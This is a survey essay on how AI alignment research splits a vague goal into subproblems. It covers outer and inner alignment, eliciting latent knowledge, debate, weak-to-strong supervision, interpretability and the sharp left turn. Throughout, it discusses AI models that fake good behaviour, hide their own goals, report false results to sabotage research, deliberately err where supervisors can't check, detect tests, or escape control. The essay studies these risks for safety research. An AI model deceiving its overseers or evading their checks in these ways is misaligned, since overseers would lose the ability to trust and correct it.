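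These mechanisms are hard to separate in practice. Radiologists who find one abnormality on a scan sometimes miss others, an error known as "satisfaction of search". They may stop searching too early, as the name suggests, but Sheridan and Reingold note that the cause is disputed and that the first finding may instead direct attention towards similar abnormalities. One way to distinguish between the two explanations would be to have chess players search for a fixed two minutes and track their eyes. If they still missed the shorter win, early stopping could not be the whole cause.

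### Do people keep familiar methods because they usually work?

Much of this has a less worrying explanation. Methods become familiar partly because they have worked before, and looking for a better one takes time. In an ordinary game, a player who stops at the five-move smothered mate loses nothing by missing the three-move mate, since both win. Stopping there was a mistake in the experiment only because the task was to find the shortest win.

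If this were the whole explanation, people should drop a familiar method when it clearly fails. Sheridan and Reingold came close to testing this. They gave 17 expert and 17 novice chess players four positions that each suggested a familiar checkmate which didn't quite work. In one position the familiar move was still good, though not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three it was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from that part of the board.

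So the players checked the familiar move and rejected it if it was bad enough, rather than following habit blindly. The comparison is imperfect because the four positions differed in other ways. The one with the good move also always came before the others, so players may have become more suspicious over time. Some of those who chose the good move had also misjudged it. Two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices had not ruled out that it led to checkmate.

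Other results are harder to explain this way. Most of Luchins's participants failed to find another method for the last water-jug problem when their usual one didn't work. The petrol-driven press had no record of success, and the engineers had good reason to reject it, but it still influenced their designs. The chess players in the eye-tracking study said they were looking for something better than the smothered mate, so they had not settled for it. A preference for what usually works can explain why people often stop at a familiar solution, but not why they keep looking in the same place when they are trying to find another.

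Sheridan and Reingold suggest that fixation may be especially harmful when people get no feedback that their approach is inferior. A chess player can often see within a few moves that a familiar attack fails. Researchers whose usual method keeps producing modest improvements may not get that feedback, because their results don't show how much better another approach would have done.

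## How do alignment agendas turn a vague goal into subproblems?

Alignment researchers disagree about both what their problem is and how to solve it. Two teams that both say they work on alignment may be trying to prevent different things, so a result that looks like progress to one can look irrelevant to the other.

### Six problems with one name

In an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, which studies how AI interacts with markets, governments and other institutions, Grietzer (2024) lists six problems that at least some people call "the alignment problem":

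- preventing a takeover by AI agents that have come to pursue goals nobody gave them
- making the way AI systems process information understandable to people
- making AI systems good at solving the problems that users or designers specify
- making sure that AI strengthens people's ability to act for themselves
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much people value them
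- making sure that AI has good long-term effects on society as a whole

Solving one of these problems doesn't automatically solve the others. A system that does exactly what its users ask could still leave them unable to manage without it. Researchers who focus on one problem therefore need a theory of how it relates to the rest, and Grietzer complains that the word "alignment" lets them leave that theory unstated. For example, many mainstream AI researchers count steady gains in reliability as alignment work, while people who worry about takeover often dismiss the same gains as ordinary AI development with a safety label. To settle this, both sides would have to say how they think reliability affects the risk of takeover.

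Grietzer mainly argues against the view that teaching AI agents human values would both prevent takeover and secure a good future. People can be good friends without fully knowing each other's values, so AI agents may not need to learn human values. Learning them may also not be enough, because an AI system could understand what people value without caring about it. One commenter thought the essay attacked a misunderstanding of the view, and Grietzer accepts that the view no longer dominates technical research.

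The philosopher Joe Carlsmith chooses a narrower problem and defines it more exactly. Carlsmith (2025), in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, is concerned with superintelligent agents, which would be far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. He distinguishes four outcomes:

- People fail if AI systems escape their control on such a scale that the systems become the dominant actors on the planet.
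- They avoid the problem if they keep control by never building superintelligent agents.
- They handle it if they build such agents and keep control, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. They might use them only for mathematics, for instance.
- They solve it if they build such agents, keep control, and can safely get the main benefits.

Solving the problem in this sense doesn't guarantee lasting safety. One developer could solve it just as another developer's AI was about to take over. Carlsmith accepts this because he mainly wants safe superintelligent help with whatever comes next.

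The definition also narrows the options for anyone who sets out to solve the problem, because never building superintelligent agents counts as avoiding it. Carlsmith thinks people should keep that option open, but he focuses on solving the problem because companies may soon build such agents whether or not it is wise.

In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, Friederich and Dung (2026) object to treating alignment as one big technical project, like the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb. They identify five assumptions behind this framing, any of which could be false: that a system is either aligned or not, that alignment is a natural category (as a chemical element is), that it is mainly a technical problem, that people can realistically achieve it, and that researchers can clearly specify how to measure it. They also warn that the framing may lead society to develop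 and deploy AI faster than is responsible, since people may expect a solution in time. The crime-metaphor experiments also tested how people respond to a description, and their results were mixed, so this effect may not be large.

### Is alignment a wicked problem?

If alignment is wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense, nobody will ever finish solving it. LaCroix (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, without relying on their term. He starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, where one party delegates a task to another that may not serve it well. An AI system can serve people badly because its objective doesn't match what they want, because they can't check what it does, or because they want different things from one another. Fixing one of these problems doesn't guarantee progress on the others.

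Predictive policing has all three problems. Arrest records are a biased proxy for crime, the bias is hard to see from outside, and the communities it affects most have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that institutions will have to keep deciding what counts as aligned enough, for whom, and what can be given up to achieve it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why "Solving Alignment" Is Likely a Category Mistake*, compares alignment to marriage and raising children, which people work at for years without solving. One commenter agreed that alignment is a wicked problem but defended the word "solve", arguing that a system good at managing and renegotiating alignment would be the solution. But people would still need a way to tell whether the system was managing alignment well, and they might disagree about that too.

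The best argument against wickedness relies on separating facts from values. Leech and colleagues argue that problems mainly about facts can have near-optimal solutions once people agree on how to score them, and that suitably precise versions of their ten hard problems are not wicked. They concede that problems directly involving human values, including alignment, are better candidates for wickedness, because they have no stopping rule and nobody can test a proposed solution.

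Much of the disagreement is therefore about scope. The goal "stop this coding agent from inserting security flaws" has a fairly clear test, but "make AI serve everyone's interests" does not. Narrowing the problem still involves values, because somebody has to decide which narrow version deserves the effort. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that values strongly influence empirical alignment research and that the field manages this influence badly. Dung wants researchers to state their values openly and let outsiders, including the public, scrutinize them.

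Even the technical part of alignment is wicked in one way, because nobody could undo an AI takeover and try again. Researchers therefore have to practise on something else, and how much they learn depends on how closely it resembles the real problem.

### The chain from goal to method

To get from "make AI well-behaved" to an experiment, a researcher has to fill in a chain such as this one:

1. An assumption about what future AI will be like: companies will train large neural networks to complete long projects with little supervision.
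2. An assumption about how it will fail: the networks will learn to hide their mistakes from the people who check their work.
3. An intermediate goal: find out what a network knows about its own mistakes.
4. A measurable task: train a model to give false answers to questions with known answers, then recover the true ones.
5. A method: train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity.

An experiment tests only whether the method succeeds at the task. The researcher also has to assume that future AI will be of this kind, that it will fail in this way, that reaching the intermediate goal would prevent the failure, and that the task is a good stand-in for the goal. An agenda can therefore be unconvincing even if its experiments are convincing. For illustration, if each of the four assumptions had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only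 41%.

People who agree on which failure to prevent can still choose different intermediate goals. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith considers a global pause in AI development, AI systems that do alignment research, enhanced human workers, and more transparent AI. None of these would make AI safe on its own, but each could put people in a better position to do so.

Researchers often make a task measurable by building a "model organism", a term borrowed from biology. They deliberately create an AI model with a known fault, then test whether their methods can find or remove it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that this lets them measure success and failure. However, researchers have to know what the fault is, and they may not know the faults that matter most.

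Researchers can contribute to such a chain by defining its terms, exploring what the definitions imply, or solving the problem once it is well-defined. It is easy to overlook the exploring, because people don't see all the consequences of a definition when they write it down. For example, suppose we define a well-behaved AI as one that acts on the values a person's behaviour reveals. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and irrational habits, so behaviour alone can't reveal the values. The definition needs a further assumption about how people make mistakes, and a team that went straight to solving the problem might have taken years to discover this. A field has to settle on a definition before it has a problem to solve, but if it settles too early, it can make rapid progress on the wrong problem.

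### Outer and inner alignment

Training a neural network is a search for a network that scores well on some objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if this search finds a **mesa-optimizer**, their term for a network that itself searches by comparing possible plans against its own objective. Alignment then has two subproblems. **Outer alignment** means closing the gap between what the programmers want and the training objective, and **inner alignment** means closing the gap between the training objective and the network's own objective.

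"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a toy example of an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers' objective gives 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but the agent might learn an objective that gives the point for reaching something red. The two objectives produce the same score in every training maze, so a perfect score can't show which one the agent has learned. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective will skilfully navigate to a red object instead of a door.

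Dividing alignment into outer and inner problems shows how an AI can fail even with a perfect training objective. It suggests a solution in two parts, a better objective and a way to control what the network learns from it. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023) reports that Alex Turner thinks the split makes matters worse. The original version assumes that developers will train AI on an explicit objective, and inner alignment matters only if training produces networks with objectives of their own. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that researchers understood very little about when this would happen, and that preventing such networks might make a solution to inner alignment unnecessary.

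The terms have since changed meaning. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, describes outer alignment as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and inner alignment as ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well where nobody can check. These definitions no longer require a network that searches through plans. They cover more of what language models do, but make it harder to say when either problem has been solved.

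In November 2025, Hubinger thought that developers had encountered only an easy form of the inner alignment problem, because models that faked good behaviour usually revealed it in their written reasoning, and that they had not really encountered the outer problem, because people could still review what models did. He was most worried about training agents to pursue goals over long periods in the real world. In early 2024, he had given such training a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic.

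Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is also worried about what training rewards. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he considers it quite possible that powerful models will either seek reward by any means or hide ambitious goals of their own. Penalizing bad behaviour might just teach them to avoid getting caught, so training on behaviour alone may not fix the problem.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

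Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI system to tell people things that it knows and they don't. ARC called it "an open problem which we believe is central to alignment". In the 2021 report that introduced it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A thief could replace the diamond with a picture that fools the cameras. The AI might have worked this out, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

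The obvious remedy is to train a "reporter", an addition to the AI that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One reports what the AI knows, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, which is when people most need the reporter.

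Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a solution by alternating between two roles. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible AI for which that strategy would produce the wrong reporter. For example, the builder might penalize complicated reporters, hoping that reporting the truth is simpler than simulating a person. The breaker replies that the AI may think in concepts so unlike human ones that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. The builder must then repair or drop the strategy.

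This resembles co-evolution in design, since each failed proposal reveals a requirement that the original problem statement left out. Unlike the Dutch train designers, though, the builder can't settle for a solution that works in most cases, because one plausible counterexample is enough to reject it. The approach exposes weaknesses that ordinary testing could miss and encourages solutions that work even in the worst case. But it assumes that an AI has definite knowledge to report, and a critic could also object that it rejects methods that would work on every AI anyone actually builds.

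Researchers have since approached eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in several ways. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form, which the misleading reporter makes unreliable. *MechELK* (Park, 2026) turns ELK into a measurable task and reports finding the model's latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where its answer was wrong or evasive. This is useful for ordinary errors, but like the deception detector, it requires someone to already know the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for limits on what any solution could do. As with the mutilated chessboard, an impossibility proof can be valuable, but it applies only to the problem its assumptions define.

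ARC itself has moved to a broader question. It now wants to explain mechanistically why a neural network behaves as it does in training, then use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model answers truthfully only when it believes it is in training. Christiano describes two bets behind this plan:

- Every surprising regularity in a computation has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually.
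- Finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that if gradient descent (the usual training procedure) can find the behaviour, it can also find the explanation. He gives this less than an even chance.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He defends the work as a backup because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance this will be clear within 6 to 12 months, which is unusually soon for such an ambitious agenda.

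### Scalable oversight through debate

Scalable oversight means rewarding AI systems for the right behaviour even when people can't efficiently judge what the systems do. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this through debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that system. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

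"AI Safety via Debate" models the judge as a computer with limited time. Without a debate, this judge can confirm an answer only if it comes with a short proof, which limits the judge to a class of problems known as NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, which researchers believe is a much larger class. At each step, one debater challenges the claim it considers weakest, so the judge only has to follow a single line of argument to its end instead of checking the whole argument.

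In 2020, Beth Barnes described the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which a dishonest debater can win by breaking a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong. Because real debaters are not perfect, the honest one may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step in a reasonable time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate that avoids this problem, but only under certain assumptions about how stable the argument is.

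The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats debate as one of the most promising approaches to scalable oversight. To make the problem measurable, AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* proposes collecting questions on which the obfuscated strategy would succeed. It also proposes tests that hide some of an AI agent's actions from the judge, to simulate the limits of human understanding. AISI also wants a research-advice test whose scores don't rise simply because models are becoming more capable in general.

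AISI researchers have also written out the assumptions that connect debate to safety. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example was an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. The agent has become good at debate.
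2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

Researchers can measure the first claim fairly directly, but the second is a linking assumption that a high debate score wouldn't establish. Few agendas state their linking assumptions this openly, and stating them gives critics a specific claim to dispute.

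Framing alignment as a debate focuses researchers on the limits of the human judge and leads them to look for a game that honest players win. This approach assumes that a true answer has a supporting argument that people can follow. As of 2026, researchers still can't be confident that this holds for superhuman AI. Christiano warns that people may become unable to tell AI assistants that have found a real threat from assistants that are raising false alarms.

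### Weak-to-strong supervision

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise AI that surpasses them at everything. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment that researchers could run straight away. A small, weak model stands in for the human supervisor and labels some examples, often wrongly. The researchers train a stronger model on these labels and see whether it outperforms its supervisor. They measured success as follows:

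performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

In the 2023 experiments, students usually did better than their supervisors. When training also reinforced the student's own confident answers, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The models are now obsolete, but researchers still use the experimental design, and in 2026 they had AI agents try to improve the results.

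The weak-to-strong frame shows that a strong model may already have the right concept and need only a rough hint, so better labels aren't the only way to improve behaviour. Measuring progress with a single number also encourages researchers to look for training changes that raise it. The main assumption is that a weak model's mistakes resemble human ones. Burns and colleagues note that future models might find human mistakes easier to imitate, and that current models may do well partly because they have already read human answers to similar questions.

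The basic set-up also assumes that the student isn't trying to exploit its supervisor's ignorance. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), work by Yang and colleagues suggests that a strong student might deliberately make mistakes in areas its weak supervisor doesn't know about if doing so earns more reward elsewhere.

### Reverse-engineering neural networks

Researchers in the remaining agenda, mechanistic interpretability, try to work out what a network is computing by examining its parts. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues argued that networks contain **features**, which respond to recognizable things, and **circuits**, which combine features into more complex ones. In an image-recognition network, for example, they found a car detector that combined detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels.

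This frame lets researchers distinguish systems that behave identically for different reasons. Hubinger considers this its main advantage as AI improves, because a more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but not necessarily at avoiding the thought that it is acting. The frame leads researchers to look for lists or maps of a network's parts, and for tools to make them, such as **sparse autoencoders**, which try to split a network's activity into simpler features. It assumes that networks have parts people can understand, and that understanding them would help people make the networks safe.

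Christiano doubts that the less ambitious versions would be enough. If researchers discover that a model is misaligned, they may have no good way to fix it, and slowing down AI development while they look for one could be very difficult. He is more hopeful about explanations strong enough to use in training, which would make this agenda similar to ARC's. But in 2026, explanations are still far from that strong. Christiano points out that anyone can give GPT-5.6 simple, randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict that number by analysing how the model works.

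### One failure in five frames

Each of these agendas would respond differently to the agent that learned to look for red objects. An inner alignment researcher would try to change the training so that the agent learns to look for doors. An ELK researcher would try to get the agent to report truthfully what it is heading for. In a debate, a second AI would point out to the judge that the red object isn't a door. A weak-to-strong researcher would test whether the agent could learn what a door is from a supervisor that sometimes makes mistakes. An interpretability researcher would look inside the network for whatever responds to red.

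Researchers in these five agendas would not normally ask who wants the agent to reach the door, or whether anyone should build the agent. LaCroix and Carlsmith raise these questions, which even a perfect result in any of the agendas would leave open.

| Agenda | Failure it targets | Intermediate goal | Measurable task | Typical method | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment | The system pursues something other than what people intended | A good training objective that the system actually adopts | See what a model does when two goals that matched in training come apart | Change the objective or the training process | What a system learns to pursue can be separated from what training rewards |
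| Eliciting latent knowledge | The system knows about a problem but doesn't report it | Truthful answers even when people can't check them | Recover the right answer when the model's stated answer is wrong | Train a reporter, or explain the network's behaviour | The system has definite knowledge to report |
| Debate | People reward bad work because they can't judge it | A game that honest systems win | See how often a limited judge reaches the right answer | Train AI systems to argue against each other | True answers have arguments that people can follow |
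| Weak-to-strong supervision | The system learns its supervisors' mistakes | Good behaviour from imperfect labels | Measure the performance gap recovered | Change how the strong model learns from the labels | Weak models make mistakes like those of humans |
| Reverse-engineering | Good behaviour hides bad reasons | An account of what the network computes | Test how well the account predicts the network's activity | Find features and circuits | Networks have parts that people can understand |

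## When does splitting alignment into parts lose part of the problem?

Nobody can work on all of alignment at once, so each agenda takes on part of it. Splitting the problem can fail if the parts affect one another so strongly that a solution to one stops working when the others change. It can also fail if the parts leave out some of the original problem, because then solving every part doesn't solve the whole.

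### When parts are separate enough to study alone

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked when people can study the parts of a complex system separately. One of his examples is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Its rooms have well-insulated walls, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will nearly match after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ widely. After several days, the temperature will be almost the same throughout the building.

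Simon called a system like this **nearly decomposable**, meaning the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. In his numerical version, heat passes between neighbouring cubicles 50 to 100 times as easily if they share a room. Over a few hours, each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over several days, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

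Someone who took readings for one afternoon might conclude that the rooms were independent, but that conclusion would not hold over the following week. A short alignment experiment could similarly mislead researchers about a system that people will use for years.

To show why separate parts are useful, Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so he loses little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that with a 1% chance of interruption at each part, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Counting every part each man has to add gives about 2,000 times as long. Hora's method works because his finished units hold together when he is interrupted.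 Alignment researchers can't count on their finished work holding up in the same way, since a method that works on today's models may fail on the next ones.

Another of his examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Working on one dial at a time helps only because the clicks show when that dial is right. Many alignment subproblems have a similar signal, such as a rising test score. But nobody has solved the whole alignment problem yet, so nobody knows whether these signals show that a part of it has been solved correctly.

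Simon noticed an exception in economics, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others but household consumption is closely linked to nearly all of them. A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested may play a similar role in alignment. It could distort a debate experiment, an honesty test and a safety evaluation at the same time, while each team leaves the problem to the others.

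### What researchers lose when they simplify the surroundings

In *Discovering Complexity*, Bechtel and Richardson examine how life scientists explain living systems by distinguishing a system's parts and functions (decomposition), then assigning each function to a structure (localization). Bechtel and Richardson treat both steps as useful rules of thumb that can fail. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends decomposition against two of their challenges and argues that near-decomposability is the wrong kind of modularity to look for in those pathways. So strong interactions between parts suggest that splitting may fail, but they don't prove that it will.

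Wimsatt (2006) explains in *Reductionism and its heuristics* why the mistakes that splitting causes tend to make a part look more self-contained than it is. A researcher studying one part has to simplify because the world is too complicated. They care most about that part, so they simplify its surroundings first and more severely. If they hold the surroundings constant, for example, they will never find out how much the part depends on them.

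Researchers can also go wrong by combining results from parts they studied under different conditions. Suppose one team shows that debate training makes models more persuasive and more accurate, and another shows that a lie detector works on models without debate training. Both teams could be right, yet the detector might fail on a debate-trained model.

Wimsatt gives an example from genetics. The study of heredity used to cover both how parents pass on traits and how those traits develop in their offspring. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues made rapid progress on the first question by locating genes on chromosomes, but they couldn't explain how genes produce traits. Critics attacked this gap for years. In 1922, Hermann Muller pointed out that mutations with very different effects on the body were equally heritable. This suggested that inheritance and development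 involve separate causal pathways, which gave biologists a good reason to study inheritance alone.

The split was productive, but it left out development, which biologists reunited with genetics and evolution only towards the end of the century. Wimsatt accepts this kind of narrowing as long as people acknowledge it. Too often, he says, they present success on the narrower problem as success on the original. He recommends redrawing the boundary and checking whether the results change. For example, an alignment team that has studied a model alone could study it and the people who rely on its advice together.

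### Five subproblems and a link

Suppose an agenda divides alignment into five subproblems, and researchers have a 90% chance of solving each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If there is also a 50% chance that the linking assumption holds, meaning that solving all five would make AI safe, the chance of overall success is about 30%.

These numbers are invented, but they show where more work would help. If researchers raise their chances on every subproblem from 90% to 99%, the overall chance rises to 48%, and further progress on the subproblems can never raise it above 50%. If they instead leave the subproblems at 90% and find a split whose linking assumption is 90% likely to hold, the overall chance rises to 53%.

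The five outcomes probably aren't independent, because different methods often share assumptions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that models behave in use as they do in tests. If they do, every method works. If they don't, each method has an independent 50% chance of working. Each method still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all five work rises to about 81%.

Shared assumptions therefore help when every method has to work, but they are dangerous when the methods are backups for one another. The same concern applies when people combine many pieces of AI-produced evidence.

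| How the five outcomes are related | All five methods work | Overall success if people need all five and the link has a 50% chance | All five fail as backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59% | 30% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Shared assumption, as above | 81% | 40% | 1 in 160 |
| All work or all fail together | 90% | 45% | 1 in 10 |

The linking assumption may also be less likely to hold when the subproblems are easy. People tend to choose subproblems they can make progress on, and a split may be easy because it leaves out the hard part. Suppose researchers have a 98% chance of solving each of five subproblems if the split leaves out the hard part, and an 82% chance if it doesn't, with even odds between the two. The average is still 90%, but the overall chance of success falls to about 19%. A team that solved all five would then have reason to trust its split less, because the chance that the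 linking assumption holds would drop from 50% to 29%.

### Does the outer and inner split make alignment harder?

In an essay that CHAI summarized, Alex Turner argues that splitting alignment into outer alignment (choosing a good training objective) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue it) turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones. He thinks the split creates difficulties that the original problem didn't have, and argues that researchers don't need to solve either of the two new problems.

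Suppose people who want an AI that makes diamonds follow the split. They build an evaluator that scores plans by how many diamonds each seems likely to produce, then train the AI to care only about the score. Turner objects that this AI wouldn't care about diamonds and would look for any plan with a high score, including plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The evaluator would have to be right about every plan a very capable AI could think of, and Turner is 95% confident that no real evaluator will be. An AI that cared about diamonds would have no such reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

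Turner compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, though lifted paws aren't the goal. Developers could likewise choose rewards that tend to produce the values they want, without trying to describe those values perfectly.

Turner's evidence comes partly from people. A soldier who dies to save his friends isn't trying to maximize the reward signals in his brain, even though those signals helped form his values. If human values develop this way, researchers who insist on inner alignment are ruling out the only process known to have produced human values. Turner admits that AI systems may learn differently, and guesses that this evidence amounts to about one bit, which would double the odds against the split.

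One commenter on the essay accepted the chisel comparison but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment should be harder. If rewards only shape an AI's values indirectly, the commenter argued, developers have even less control over what it ends up wanting. Turner agrees that alignment is still difficult and says the main task is to learn how rewards shape what a network cares about. He also accepts that simply rewarding the desired result can be fine in a game such as chess, whose rules define winning exactly.

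Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the two terms, has conceded part of the criticism. Turner quotes him as saying that "our biggest mistake" was to presume that the right approach is to find a good objective and then a model that optimizes it. He and Turner also discussed a looser version, in which a person rewards an AI for reaching gold coins. A clever AI could fool the person, but that doesn't matter if training produces an AI that simply wants gold coins. Hubinger thought developers would still need enough varied rewards to rule out an AI that wants silver coins too. Turner objected much less to this version.

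Hubinger still used the split in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, mainly to sort dangers and check which ones had appeared. For example, he lowered his estimate of the chance that pre-training alone would cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models that learn to predict text had not become agents with their own goals. This kind of assessment doesn't require assuming that a solution must have two matching parts.

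Turner's criticism is therefore convincing against using the split as a plan, but much less so against using it as a checklist, which can be useful even if its items overlap. The two parts interact too strongly to solve separately, since changing the training objective also changes the goals the network learns. In an interview that Turner quotes, Paul Christiano said he doesn't think anyone can look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner alignment.

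### Do most agendas leave out the hard part?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, made a broader complaint in 2022. He argued that an AI system's abilities will at some point start to work far outside the situations it was trained on, but its good behaviour won't carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, and it produced people who enjoy food and sex. When people later understood what selection had favoured, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented contraception.

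Soares expects this gap because accurate thinking is useful almost everywhere, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same abilities. He sees no similar pressure towards its developers' goals. A team could therefore train a system to accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and conclude that alignment was easy, but the system could lose both properties when it became much more capable.

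In a second essay, Soares asks whether various agendas would solve this problem if they succeeded. Eliciting latent knowledge depends on a reporter that can interpret the AI's thinking. The reporter may stop being able to do this if the AI suddenly develops unfamiliar concepts, and if the reporter becomes capable enough to keep up, developers need to explain why it will stay honest. In his view, the proposal moves the hard part into the reporter without solving it. *Please wonder about the hard parts of the alignment problem* makes a similar point about oversight, arguing that balancing the parts of a system doesn't determine what the whole system will aim for.

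Soares wrote most of the researchers' replies himself and warned that he had probably misrepresented some of them, so his essay is better evidence of his own view than of theirs. But it includes real replies from Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who were training image classifiers to ask for help with ambiguous images, such as a smiling face with the word "sad" written on it. Gorman agreed that aligning advanced AI isn't just a larger version of making classifiers reliable, but argued that researchers still have to scale the problem down to something they can start on now. She hoped that some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong said that after years of work, philosophy and mathematics had stopped producing the key insights, at least for the time being, while experiments had already improved their understanding of the problem.

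Soares's colleague Rob Bensinger replied that the two problems were as different as building a safe bridge and building a safe elevator. Soares thought it was worth having AI ask about ambiguous cases, but couldn't see how this would help anyone choose a highly capable system's goal. The main question is whether lessons from weaker systems will still apply after the change Soares expects. Armstrong and Gorman's approach is reasonable if abilities and good behaviour improve together gradually, but if abilities suddenly improve and good behaviour doesn't keep up, years of good results may be a poor guide to what happens next.

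Current results can't easily settle this. Soares said in advance that he wouldn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, and he acknowledged that, inconveniently, sceptics may not see convincing evidence until it is too late. He said two things could change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence, or AI systems passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify the thresholds. People who are more optimistic about current methods also admit that the hardest test is still to come. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode".

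Even if Soares is right about the danger, it doesn't follow that every agenda has to address it. He supports interpretability research and efforts to avoid the problem, for instance by using only narrow AI systems. His complaint is about how the field divides its effort. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas that each addressed the hard part, he would start to think the odds were favourable. This is the same argument as the case for backups, and it depends on the agendas not sharing the same mistaken assumption.

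### Dividing one question among many helpers

Researchers have also tried **factored cognition**, which divides a single question into small pieces that different people or AI systems can answer without knowing much about the rest. If it works, people could supervise a very capable AI by checking many small steps, each within their abilities.

In an experiment it reported in 2020, the non-profit research organization Ought tested this with arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants caught some of the false claims by spotting implausible steps, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. It expected larger arguments, more varied evidence and better instructions to improve the results.

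In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that dividing a problem well is often the hardest part of solving it, and that people are generally bad at it. Near-decomposability helps explain why, since people need to know which interactions are strong to draw good boundaries, and they may not find out until they have nearly solved the problem. One reply is that small experiments with people are weak evidence about AI helpers, which developers can copy thousands of times and train to divide problems, but more helpers won't help if the question can't be divided well.

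Debate avoids some of this difficulty because the debaters choose which steps the judge sees, but the evidence is mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short arguments for opposing answers didn't help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates did better in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which the judges couldn't read the whole story they were asked about. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read it, and 74% of the time after questioning one such person, who might be defending the wrong answer.

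In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI systems as both debaters and judges. The judges again did better with debate than with a single, possibly misleading adviser. They also did clearly better with debate than alone on reading tasks where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

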